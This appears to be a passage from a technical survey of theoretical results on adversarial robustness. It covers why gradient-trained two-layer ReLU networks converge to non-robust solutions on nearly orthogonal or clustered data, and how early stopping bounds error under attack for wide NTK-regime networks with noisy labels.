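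Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to non-robust networks under more general conditions. Their training set has m examples of length √d with small inner products, and each label has a fixed share of the examples. If no inner product exceeds p in absolute value, m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). For every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single perturbation of size at most of order √(d/m) changes the predicted class of every training example when it is added to the negative examples and subtracted from the positive ones. With on the order of d nearly orthogonal examples, this size stays bounded as d grows. With about √d random examples, it is of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. In both cases, a network exists that withstands perturbations of order √d.

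The perturbation points in the direction of the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. By the KKT conditions, each neuron's input weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Subtracting the perturbation from a positive example therefore never raises the input to a neuron with positive output weight, and it raises the input to every neuron with negative output weight (a negative neuron). The first part of the perturbation brings all the negative neurons to their activation threshold, and the rest activates them together. The argument does not depend on the network's width or starting weights, and the same perturbation works for every network that gradient flow could reach from this training set.

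Vardi and colleagues also tested larger training sets than the theorem allows, with up to d^1.5 random examples in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They counted an example as on the margin if its score was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the examples were on the margin by this definition, and one perturbation much smaller than √d changed the class of all of them. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

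### Clusters and unseen inputs

The theorem covers only training examples, and usually requires fewer of them than the input dimension d. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The training set needs only about k examples, up to logarithmic factors, and can be much larger than d.

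Every network that satisfies the KKT conditions then classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But if each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's classification of almost all inputs. A network with one neuron per cluster, each with input weights equal to 4/d times the cluster's centre and a bias of −2, is just as accurate, and perturbations of size √d/8 do not change its classifications.

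The difference comes from how many cluster centres affect the output near a given input. In the robust network, only the neuron for the input's own cluster is active, so the gradient has length 4/√d. If a linear classifier's weights are the sum of all k centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d, its gradient has length about √(k/d). Trained networks respond to perturbations along all k centres as this linear classifier does, even though they are nonlinear.

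These results are for very high-dimensional inputs. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, the paper's separation condition requires about 1.4 million input dimensions for two clusters. With 784 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1/28, it still allows only two clusters. The gap between the trained and the robust network grows as √k, where k is the number of clusters, so it is large only when there are many clusters.

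Later work studied how training produces such networks. Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that under gradient flow, neurons' weight vectors converge to averages of the cluster centres. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent on similar data and finds that each neuron's weight vector tends to become a weighted average of several features, here the cluster centres. The two-neuron network in the table is an extreme case of this averaging. Averaging keeps the norm small because one neuron can respond to many clusters, but it also lets a single perturbation act on all of them.

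In the law of robustness, networks fail to be robust because they have too few neurons. Here the labels are clean and a wide enough network could be robust, but training still tends to find a solution that is not robust.

### Stopping before the noise is fitted

Noisy labels add a different problem, which early stopping can avoid. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The relevant norm here is the kernel's own, not the Barron norm. The task is regression, with labels equal to a smooth function of the input plus normally distributed noise. The adversary can move each test input by up to r in ℓ2.

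If the true function has s square-integrable derivatives, no method can guarantee a squared error under attack below the order of

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term is the unavoidable error from the attack, and the second is the usual error from learning from n examples. Hou and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches this rate for s > d/2 if we stop it at time n^((d + 1)/(2s + d)). Stopping at that time keeps the kernel norm bounded on average.

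If training continues until the network fits every label, the squared error under attack is at least a constant times log(n rᵈ), provided n rᵈ grows without limit. Up to a constant, n rᵈ is the number of training examples within the adversary's reach. The network reproduces the label noise at each of them, so the adversary can move the test input to the example with the largest noise. With 400 examples spread over [0, 1] and r = 0.05, about 40 are within reach, and the largest noise among them is typically more than twice the noise's standard deviation.

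Some methods with good ordinary accuracy have the same problem. In 2023, Haas and colleagues designed a kernel that fits noisy labels with very narrow spikes. Its ordinary error shrinks to zero as the data grow, because a random test input almost never lands on a spike. Hou and colleagues show that the kernel's error under attack still grows without limit.

They computed the error over time for data with one, five and ten input variables, with the ten-variable data taken from a diabetes dataset. In every case the error fell at first and later rose. A ReLU network with 100,000 neurons trained on ten noisy points showed the same pattern, and by the end of training its function had sharp peaks at the training points. Adversarial training doesn't remove the need to stop early. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Fu and Wang that very long adversarial training eventually makes such wide networks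 less robust.

The logarithmic growth matters mainly in low dimensions. In the five-variable experiment, the average number of the 400 training examples within a distance of 0.05 of a test input is below 0.001, and the error levelled off at a high value. For images, an adversary restricted to small perturbations will hardly ever reach another training example.
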